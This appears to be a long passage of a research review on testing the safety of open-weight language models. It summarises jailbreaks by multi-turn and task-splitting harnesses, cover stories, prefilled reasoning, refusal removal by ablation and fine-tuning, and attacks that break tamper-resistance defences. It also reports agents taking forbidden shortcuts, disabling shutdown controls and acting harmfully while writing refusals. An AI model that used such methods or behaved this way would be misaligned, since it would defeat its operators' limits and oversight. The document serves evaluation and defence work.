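Even a simple harness that only keeps a conversation going helps an attacker more than a single prompt does. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models as released. On average, attacks succeeded 13 per cent of the time with a single prompt and 64 per cent with a conversation of several turns. The rate for conversations ranged from 26 per cent for Google's small Gemma 3 1B to 93 per cent for Mistral Large 2. Some of the increase may come from having more attempts. The researchers work for Cisco, which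 sells a product to defend against such attacks, and they relied on a language model to judge success, so the exact figures deserve some caution, though the gap is large enough to remain even if there was considerable error.

A harness can also divide a task so that no single call reveals its overall purpose. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, first whole and then as a series of steps that each looked harmless. The agents kept no memory of the conversation from one step to the next. Six agents, including one built on the open-weight GLM-5.3, refused 88 to 96 per cent of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17 per cent of the divided ones. They fully completed at most 2.8 per cent of the whole tasks and 43 to 68 per cent of the divided ones. The seventh, built on the open-weight Qwen3-Coder, refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks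 even when given them whole.

Kothamasu and colleagues also ran a small Llama model whose refusals had already been removed by directional ablation. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks but completed none. For tasks this hard, someone who can rent a strong model but can't run one gains little by removing refusals from a small one.

Training also can't prevent every failure when a hostile harness divides a task into steps. A model given one innocuous step, with no record of the others, has no basis for refusing it. Testers therefore have to distinguish these failures from failures of training.

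### A larger experiment with smaller effects

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran a far larger experiment and got much less alarming results. He tested six models on four published benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and the ability to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. He gave the models each question directly and through three harnesses. He collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

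| Configuration | What it does | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sends the question to the model once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | Lets the model reason, call simple tools and read the results | 75.1% |
| Critic | Has a second copy of the model review the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

Before collecting data, Gringras decided to treat results within 2 percentage points of each other as equivalent, and both ReAct and the critic fell within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 points, which is about one extra unsafe response in every 14.

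Much of that loss came from a change in the question. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and when map-reduce split a question up, the calls that handled the parts usually did not receive the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on five of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of them safely when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce, and it answered 186 safely with the options restored. The share of the loss recovered was

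(186 − 157) / (189 − 157) = 29/32 ≈ 91%

The recovery was 66 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2, 63 per cent for Mistral Large 2, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The restored version also included an instruction to consider the options, which may account for part of the improvement.

Gringras's experiment and that of Lee and colleagues can detect different things, so his results don't refute theirs. With tens of thousands of responses, Gringras could measure an average shift of less than 1 point and establish that two harnesses made practically no difference overall, which would be impossible with fifty requests. But his experiment had no adversary looking for a weakness, and most of its questions asked the model to pick an answer, whereas Lee and colleagues asked it for harmful help. His experiment therefore provides little information about how badly the model behaves when someone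 is trying to make it misbehave.

His harnesses also intervened less than one might expect from their names. The ReAct harness called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool, and it made that second call in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with usable logs. In the other three quarters, the model answered in a single call, much as it would have without a harness. A harness has many more chances to change the behaviour of an agent that works for hours and whose every action depends on what the harness reports.

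Large changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49 to 32 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11 to 30 per cent for Llama 4, while the average over all models moved by 0.4 points. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a similar pattern in success at ordinary tasks. With the same Qwen model in two harnesses, 75 of 570 cases succeeded only in the first and 59 only in the second. Outcomes therefore differed in 134 cases, although the total number of successes differed by only 16.

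A typical harness probably has little effect on the average model on ordinary questions, but particular combinations of model and harness can still produce large changes. A deployer runs only one combination, and the average over six models and four benchmarks is a poor guide to it. Gringras reaches the same conclusion and recommends testing each configuration.

### Harnesses that strengthen refusal

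A harness can also make a model refuse more harmful tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a framework in which the model plans, checks its plan for possible harm, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool. MOSAIC raised refusals of harmful tasks from 0 to 92 per cent for GPT-4o and from 0 to 91 per cent for GPT-5, without retraining either model.

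The baseline refusal rates were zero, although both models refuse plenty of requests in ordinary chat. The baseline agents had no refusal tool, so part of the rise comes from giving them a way to refuse that the evaluation could count. The measure of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed less. It fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5. The harness also made the models refuse 19 and 24 per cent of harmless tasks, up from none.

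Agarwal and colleagues trained the open-weight models to use the framework, so those results don't show how much of the change came from the harness and how much from the training. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87 per cent of harmful tasks afterwards, up from 74. Phi-4's refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94 to 88 per cent, and its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43 to 19 per cent. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that, even without an explicit safety check, agents that could run follow-up searches were harder to mislead with unreliable web pages, because they could compare sources.

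A protective harness is an improvement for deployers who don't modify the model's weights, but anyone evaluating the model's training has to test the model without it.

### Tests of restraint

Most of this evidence is about refusal, and most of the rest is about resistance to hidden instructions. There is much less evidence about the kind of restraint the earning agent needs.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the nearest test in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an approved route and a shortcut that the rules forbade in most versions of the job. The shortcuts included taking credits from another team's budget, using an account with a higher quota, and disabling the controls that were about to shut a machine down. The rules against these shortcuts closely resemble the earning agent's limits. The agents took the shortcut in 86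 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those. Blocking the approved route, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This shows that circumstances can weaken restraint in models that mostly keep to the rules. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used the same simple harness for every model to make the results comparable, so they did not measure how much the harness matters. The earlier work they review gives some reason to expect that it does. In some of these studies, agents often sabotaged their own shutdown, and a follow-up traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt. In others, agents rarely schemed in realistic settings, but short additions to the prompt that encouraged independence changed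 the results considerably. Since the harness supplies most of what the model reads, it can introduce ambiguous instructions or encourage independence by accident.

Published tests tend either to measure refusal across different harnesses or to measure restraint in a single fixed harness. No published test appears to measure restraint across different hostile harnesses.

### A hostile-harness test of the earning agent

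*OpenART* (2026), a framework for attacking agents in simulated settings, has a structure that would suit such a test. Each scenario consists of a harmless task, a working environment that changes over a long run, and a hidden contract that defines safe conduct. For the earning agent, the contract would contain the limits on earnings, accounts and shutdown.

The evaluator has to write the contract carefully. If the harness tells the agent to continue past 1,000 dollars, the evaluator must decide beforehand whether that message comes from someone entitled to raise the limit. If it does, the agent is following instructions when it continues. If the harness hides the running total and gives the agent no other way to find it, an agent that overshoots is in the same position as the model that saw only one harmless step. A fair version lets the agent look up its balance and records whether it does.

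The test also needs a baseline. Lee and colleagues subtracted the bare model's success rate from the rate in each harness, which separates a weakness the model already had from one the harness brought out. A bare model can't earn money, so here the baseline would be a minimal harness with the task, the tools and an honest record. The evaluator should report the failure rate in each harness as well as the difference from the baseline, because the difference can be small even when the failure rate is high. DrugAgent, for example, raised the success rate of the adaptive attack on GPT-5.2 by only 2 points, from 56 to 58 per cent. It also matters whether the agent still earns anything, since a harness that leaves it too confused to work will make it look restrained.

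A fixed set of hostile harnesses is not enough, because an attacker learns from failure. With GPT-5.5 in STELLA, direct requests succeeded 4 per cent of the time, the same rate as without the harness, and an evaluator who stopped there would have cleared the model. The adaptive attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of adversary for agents. Its attacking program varies what it plants and where, checks whether the attack worked, and revises it if it didn't. For the earning agent, an equivalent program would revise the harness's messages and record of events after each run in which the agent kept to its limits. These runs would use simulated money in a closed environment.

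The evaluator should score what the agent did and not only what it wrote. Chen and colleagues found that agents in two widely used frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then wrote a refusal. In Bai and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw explicitly identified the danger in 92 per cent of runs, and the hidden instruction still succeeded in 55 per cent. An earning agent that writes "target reached, stopping now" and then makes another sale has failed. The evidence is in the account balance, the list of accounts and the processes still running after the shutdown notice.

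The length of the run also matters, because the harness in this example never stops prompting the agent. If each prompt independently has probability p of leading the agent past its limit, the chance of at least one breach in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent and n is 100, that chance is 63 per cent. Real failures are unlikely to be independent. DrugAgent's average success rate of 50 per cent per attempt would imply 87.5 per cent within three independent attempts, but Lee and colleagues observed 72 per cent, which suggests that some requests fail repeatedly and others hardly ever. The safest course is to run the agent for as long as deployers would, because extrapolating from short runs could overstate or understate the risk.

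Finally, some of the test harnesses must be kept out of training. A developer who trains and tests the model on the same set of hostile harnesses may find only that it has learned to recognise them. Changing the wording does little to fix this. It would be better to hold back whole kinds of pressure, for instance by training against harnesses that urge the agent to continue and testing with ones that bury the shutdown notice. GLM-5.2's results ranged from 13 per cent in one harness to 55 per cent in another, which suggests that good behaviour in one harness may not carry over to others.

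### The number of possible harnesses

No evaluator can try every harness, and people write new ones all the time, so a pass does not prove how the model will behave in the worst case.

For ordinary deployers the objection is weaker, since they don't choose harnesses in order to cause trouble. An evaluator could draw n harnesses at random from those in use. If the model passes in all of them, then with 95 per cent confidence the share of harnesses in which it would fail is below

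1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 45 per cent for 5 harnesses, about 10 per cent for 30 and 1 per cent for 300. Lee and colleagues used five harnesses, which is enough to prove that a problem exists but gives almost no information about how common it is. The calculation also requires harnesses to be drawn at random, which is hard to arrange when many companies keep theirs private. It offers no protection against an attacker, who picks the harness that works.

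Automated search can help testers try more of the harnesses attackers might use, but a thousand generated harnesses may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas. *AgenticRed* (2026) used language models to evolve systems for attacking other models. It found effective designs, but they tended to converge on similar approaches because the models generating them were trained on the same published research.

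Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the safety test whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the way the harness coordinates them changes. A company that hosts its own agent can do this, but the developer of an open-weight model never sees most of the harnesses people build, so much of this testing falls to deployers. The developer could help by publishing its hostile harnesses with the weights for deployers to adapt to their own systems. However, published harnesses can end up in the training data of later models, and the developer would then need new ones to test those models fairly.

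## The view that developers should test the modified model instead

The third view is that, before publishing a model's weights, the developer should remove the safeguards itself, make the model as dangerous as a determined attacker could, and measure what it can then do. The developer cannot take back published weights, so it needs to know beforehand how much harm the model could do once someone has removed its safeguards. Refusal rates and passes in a hostile harness don't measure this, because they describe a version of the model that this person won't be running.

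In such a test, the evaluator has already removed the model's restraint, so the harness should help the model perform rather than test its restraint. It should supply good tools, a memory and repeated attempts, because a poor harness would make the model look less capable than it is.

For the earning agent, the evaluator would train away the limits and then test how much money the agent could raise, how many accounts it could open, and whether it could keep running after its operator tried to shut it down. Publishing the agent would add little danger if the stripped version could barely earn 50 dollars, even if its restraint gave no protection. But if the stripped version could steal millions, publication would be unsafe however well the agent scored on restraint.

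Casper and colleagues argue for such tests because the developer cannot monitor what users do with the weights, and users can add harmful capabilities as well as remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make this harder.

The attacker's budget is therefore part of the test. Let C(b) be the highest level of dangerous capability that someone can get from the model by spending at most b on harnesses and modifications. C(b) can't fall as b rises, because someone with a million dollars can do anything that someone with 200 dollars can. A test of the modified model estimates C at one budget, and the result means little unless the evaluator states that budget.

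### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

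The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then tried to raise its dangerous capabilities. For biology, they trained it on expert material while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string.

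The main baseline was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

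One of the biology tests asked for free-form answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, but the modified model scored above the human expert baseline. An evaluator who had tested only the released version would not have found out how well the model could answer the questions.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as mismanaging time, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

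Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways of drawing out the model's ability, including a harness that generated several actions at each step and had the model choose among them. None added more than 4 percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. Someone searching source code offline might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

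### What the comparison established

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not substantially advance them, and OpenAI considered this when deciding to release the model. The conclusion depends on comparisons that have errors in both directions.

The researchers modified gpt-oss but not the other open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from its rivals. This overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, which errs on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 is less cautious. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that never refused, which the public could not use, as an upper estimate of what people could get out of o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up their requests. A model that falls a little short of that estimate could still give people something they did not have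 before.

A rule based only on comparisons with existing models also allows risk to build up. Suppose developers may release any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous capability. Ten releases in a row, each scoring 4 points higher than the last, would all pass, and together they would raise the best open model's score by 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

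Open models are improving quickly, so the finding that gpt-oss was a weak hacker in August 2025 is very weak evidence about open models now. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

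### The safety gap and model size

Testing a model both before and after removing its safeguards shows how much of its apparent safety depends on them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions the safety gap. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They combined two simpler measures instead. Accuracy, a, is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that the model answers correctly, and compliance, c, is the share of open-ended dangerous requests that it answers. Their estimate of effective dangerous capability is

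E = a × c

If removing the safeguards raises compliance from c to c' and leaves accuracy unchanged, the safety gap is

ac' − ac = a(c' − c)

In an invented example, a small model has an accuracy of 30 per cent and a large one 75 per cent. Both comply with 5 per cent of dangerous requests as released and 95 per cent after modification. If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, the released models score 1.5 and 3.75 per cent, so they look about equally safe. The modified models score 28.5 and 71.25 per cent. Modification raises the small model's score by 27 points and the large model's by 67.5, because the large model was already more accurate.

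Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models got larger. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, gives the hazardous biology results for five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models answered more of the knowledge questions correctly, and compliance rose sharply in the modified versions.

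This is a strong argument against relying on refusal rates when deciding whether to release a model. Even if a developer trained each new model to refuse as well as the last, the danger from modified copies would still grow.

The estimate is rough, however. If each multiple-choice question has four options, a model that knows nothing will still get about 25 per cent right by guessing, so with 95 per cent compliance its effective dangerous capability would be about 24 per cent. Multiplying the two measures also assumes that a model's free-form answers are as good as its choices from a list. Modification can make free-form answers worse, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning harmed ordinary replies more than directional ablation did. They tested only these two methods of removal, with small datasets. The direction of the trend is more convincing than any single value of E.

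### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

By September 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), could do some of what gpt-oss could not. Researchers at Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, tested what the model could do and how easily people could get past its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software, for example to seize control of it) by itself.

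*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of them. In a separate day-long session that needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found several unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that read files from a visitor's computer.

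The researchers also tested whether GLM-5.3 would help with an attack in a simulated world. It refused when they asked outright, so they tried three ways around the refusal, with 50 runs of each variant.

| Method | Does it change the weights? | GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is taking part in a security exercise | No | 64% |
| Writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it | No | 92% |
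| Directional ablation | Yes | 100% |

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. But only the cover story allowed a fair comparison, because customers cannot edit Claude's weights or write the start of its reasoning through Anthropic's API.

Removing the refusals took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly 4,400 dollars. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about 1,200 dollars. Both figures are far below the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, but Anthropic only tried to make its model willing to comply, while OpenAI also tried to make its model more capable. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the refusal rate of Anthropic's modified model fell from more than 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent, and the model did no worse on science questions.

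These results support the third view less clearly than they first appear to. The two methods that left the weights alone got the model to comply 64 and 92 per cent of the time, so a hostile-harness test would have exposed most of the weakness. With 50 runs per variant, the difference between 92 and 100 per cent is about four runs. A hostile-harness test could not have shown how dangerous that compliance was, because measuring that required the exploit tests.

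Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the findings of full compliance and of a 12 per cent success rate for exploit attempts came from separate sets of tests. Multiplying the two would not give a real attacker's success rate, because the tasks were different and an attacker can try more than once.

### How scoring changes the result

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 twelve days before Anthropic did. According to Vonk, CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date but put it about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, the benchmark with the 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent in CAISI's tests, about five times the 12 per cent Anthropic reported.

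The two organisations counted differently. Anthropic counted the share of attempts that produced a complete exploit. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress. If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three would be

1 − 0.88³ ≈ 32%

Extra attempts can therefore explain only part of the difference. The rest must come from partial credit and perhaps other differences in the set-up. A threshold such as "do not release above 50 per cent" would lead to opposite decisions under the two methods, so a developer has to specify the scoring method along with the threshold.

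Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, as Vonk notes. It sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI separately found strong cyber capability, so it is hard to dismiss the warning on those grounds.

A capability test also does not predict how much harm will follow. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports a reply to Anthropic from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

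### What developers publish before release

In 2025, few developers published anything like OpenAI's test. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what three large open-weight developers had disclosed. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported low compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy for Qwen 2.5. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

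Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

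Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases of this sort because a developer can still change its plans based on what early users find. But the delay did not fix the problem that Anthropic later measured. Z.ai described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the first two, and Anthropic removed the third.

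*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Such scores can be close to those of a modified model if the original doesn't refuse the tasks. For example, removing gpt-oss's refusals didn't change its performance in cybersecurity, but it revealed knowledge of biology that the refusals had hidden. A developer who publishes a capability score should therefore report how often the model refused.

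### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from this. The Act does not specify a test of a model without its safeguards, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers comes closer to doing so. Under the code, safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking account of how the developer releases the model, and evaluators should match the methods that realistic attackers would use to draw out its capabilities. A developer would find it hard to meet both provisions for an open-weight model without modifying it, though the code leaves the design of the test to the developer.

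California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to test a modified model.

The US government does its own testing, but for some important open models it has published the results too late to affect the release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 8. CAISI published its results for GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights were released. Such late results can still help defenders prepare and give the next developer a baseline, but by then anyone who wanted the weights could have copied them.

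### Whether the evaluator's attack is strong enough

A test of the modified model measures only the capabilities the evaluator managed to draw out, so real attackers may do better. Wallace and colleagues had access to OpenAI's own training methods and still listed several ways they might have fallen short. Their harnesses were basic, and other researchers had obtained better results with harnesses that divide work among several agents. Their training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Further training on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out might have restored knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

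The evaluator's modification can also damage the model and make it look safer than it is, as happened when one of FAR.AI's modified models stopped reasoning. Evaluators can check for this by testing the modified model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If it has become worse at ordinary programming, its failure to write an exploit is weak evidence that a more careful attacker would also fail.

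Attackers also have more time. The developer tests once, before release, but attackers can apply every later improvement in harnesses and training to the same weights. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, though nobody has a reliable way to set one. To use invented figures, if the limit on some test is 50 per cent and the developer expects better methods to add up to 15 points over the next two years, it should release the model only if the modified version scores below 35 per cent.

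Comparisons with other open models are somewhat more reliable than absolute scores, because attackers can apply new methods to the older models too. If a better harness adds 10 points to the scores of both the new model and its closest rival, the difference between them stays the same. The comparison fails if the new model is easier to improve than its rivals, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

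These weaknesses are a reason to treat a reassuring result with caution. They don't justify testing the unmodified model instead, since that test leaves out even the attacks the evaluator knows how to carry out. A worrying result is much harder to dismiss, because if an evaluator with $4,400 can make the model dangerous by modifying its weights, a better attacker can too.

### What a capability test leaves out

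The other objection is that a capability test doesn't tell ordinary deployers how their agent will behave. Suppose the evaluator removes the earning agent's limits and finds that it can't commit serious fraud or resist shutdown. That might justify publishing the weights. But a small business that downloads the original model depends on those limits, and the test doesn't show whether the agent will stop at 1,000 dollars when the harness keeps telling it to continue.

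A measure of how well a model attacks other systems would not reveal that it might break its own deployer's rules, so the two need separate tests. For example, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, that it violated instructions.

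Tests of modified models have also concentrated on a few kinds of severe misuse. Wallace and colleagues covered biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's framework, because they judged that gpt-oss was not close to high capability in that area. Neither their tests nor Anthropic's measured whether a stripped agent could gather money and accounts over a long run or keep itself running against its operator's wishes. Cybersecurity skill would help with both, but so would planning, persuasion and managing money, which an exploit benchmark doesn't measure.

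A developer of the earning agent therefore needs both tests, because they inform different decisions. If the modified agent could empty strangers' bank accounts, the developer should not publish the weights, even if the original reliably stops at 1,000 dollars. If it could not, the developer can publish them, and the hostile-harness results can then help the business decide whether to leave the agent running overnight.

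## Can weights be trained to resist modification?

If a model's restraint could survive modification, a pass in a hostile harness would apply to downloaded copies of the model as well as hosted ones. The three views therefore disagree first about tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to weights or activations while the model stays useful.

Even partial resistance to modification could matter. In the earlier invented example, modifying the weights cost 50 dollars and finding a hostile harness cost 10,000. If better training raised the cost of modification to 50,000 dollars, the holder of the weights would look for a harness instead, and the developer's harness tests would measure an obstacle this person faced.

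### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which includes simulated attacks in training. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which can be fragile. Training then repeatedly copies the current model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. After each attack, it adjusts the original model's weights so that a similar attack would achieve less, while keeping the model good at ordinary text.

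In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_harm(A(θ))] + λ₂ · L_useful(θ)

Here A is a fine-tuning attack drawn from a set, A(θ) is the weights it produces, and E is the average over attacks. L_harm is large when the attacked copy is harmful. L_useful is large when the unattacked model predicts harmless text badly, or when its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. The two λs set how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. Ordinary safety training penalises only L_harm(θ), the model's harmfulness before any attack.

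It is impractical to calculate exactly how a change in θ would alter the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run. TAR instead calculates which small change would make the attacked copy less harmful, and applies that change to the original weights.

The choice of L_harm made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack, then fell as the attacker recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they did better by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about each next word. For refusal, they trained the attacked copy to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

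TAR's results on hazardous knowledge looked strong. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.5. With TAR, it scored 28.1 before any attack and an average of 35.2 across 26 fine-tuning attacks. Under the same attacks, models with four other defences recovered to between 61 and 66. TAR also lowered the model's score on questions about other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7.

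TAR's results were much weaker on refusal, which is closer to restraint than factual knowledge is. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on average against the model trained with TAR, compared with 72.5 per cent against the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Making harmful training damage the model

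Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach with SEAM, which aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

Fine-tuning follows gradients. The gradient of a training error is a list with one number per weight, showing how the error would change if that weight increased, and each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples and g_u the gradient on useful ones. If an attacker takes a step of size η on harmful examples, the error on useful tasks, L_u, becomes approximately

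L_u(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_u(θ) − η(g_h · g_u)

The harmful step's effect on useful tasks depends on whether the two gradients point in similar directions. For example, a model with only two weights might have g_h = (3, 4) and η = 0.01. If g_u = (4, 3), the dot product is 24, and the harmful step lowers the error on useful tasks by 0.24. If g_u = (−4, −3), the dot product is −24, and the same step raises the error by 0.24.

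SEAM trains the model into the second situation by minimising

L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_h, g_u)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions (it is −0.96 in the second case above). L_unlearn makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps to restore that ability, and the extra steps do more damage to the model. L_refuse keeps the model refusing harmful requests in ordinary use, and α and β set the balance between the terms. When Wang and colleagues dropped the cosine term, attacks left the model's general ability largely intact, so the damage comes from the opposed gradients.

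On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, SEAM barely changed the average score on four general tests, which fell from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. The model also remained about as easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks. Under the strongest of the main attacks, the general score fell below 30 per cent, close to guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 per cent and its general score is above 30. None of their main attacks met both conditions, but one attack in a separate test narrowly did. When the harmful examples came from categories that the defence had not trained on, the mildest attack produced 11.7 per cent harmfulness with a general score of 49.7. The undefended model reached 27.1 per cent under the same attack.

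Even if SEAM worked as intended, the attacker would lose only the copy they were training. They would still have the original download and could try again, this time also training on useful tasks. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood one such attack, but they leave to future research both very large models and attacks designed specifically to preserve the model's abilities.

### Why claims of resistance often fail

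Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks used to test it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. Several of them had also worked on the 2023 experiment in which ten harmless examples undid refusal. The team mostly used the kinds of attack that each defence's developers had said it could withstand.

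Repeating the attacks was enough to break both defences. The TAR researchers had reported that, of three particular attacks, two failed completely and the third restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original code, changing only the random seed. The reported figures fell within the range of their results, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60 per cent for every attack, close to the undefended model's score. The original test of RepNoise had involved no randomness. When the team shuffled the training examples, the best runs at two of three attack strengths made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

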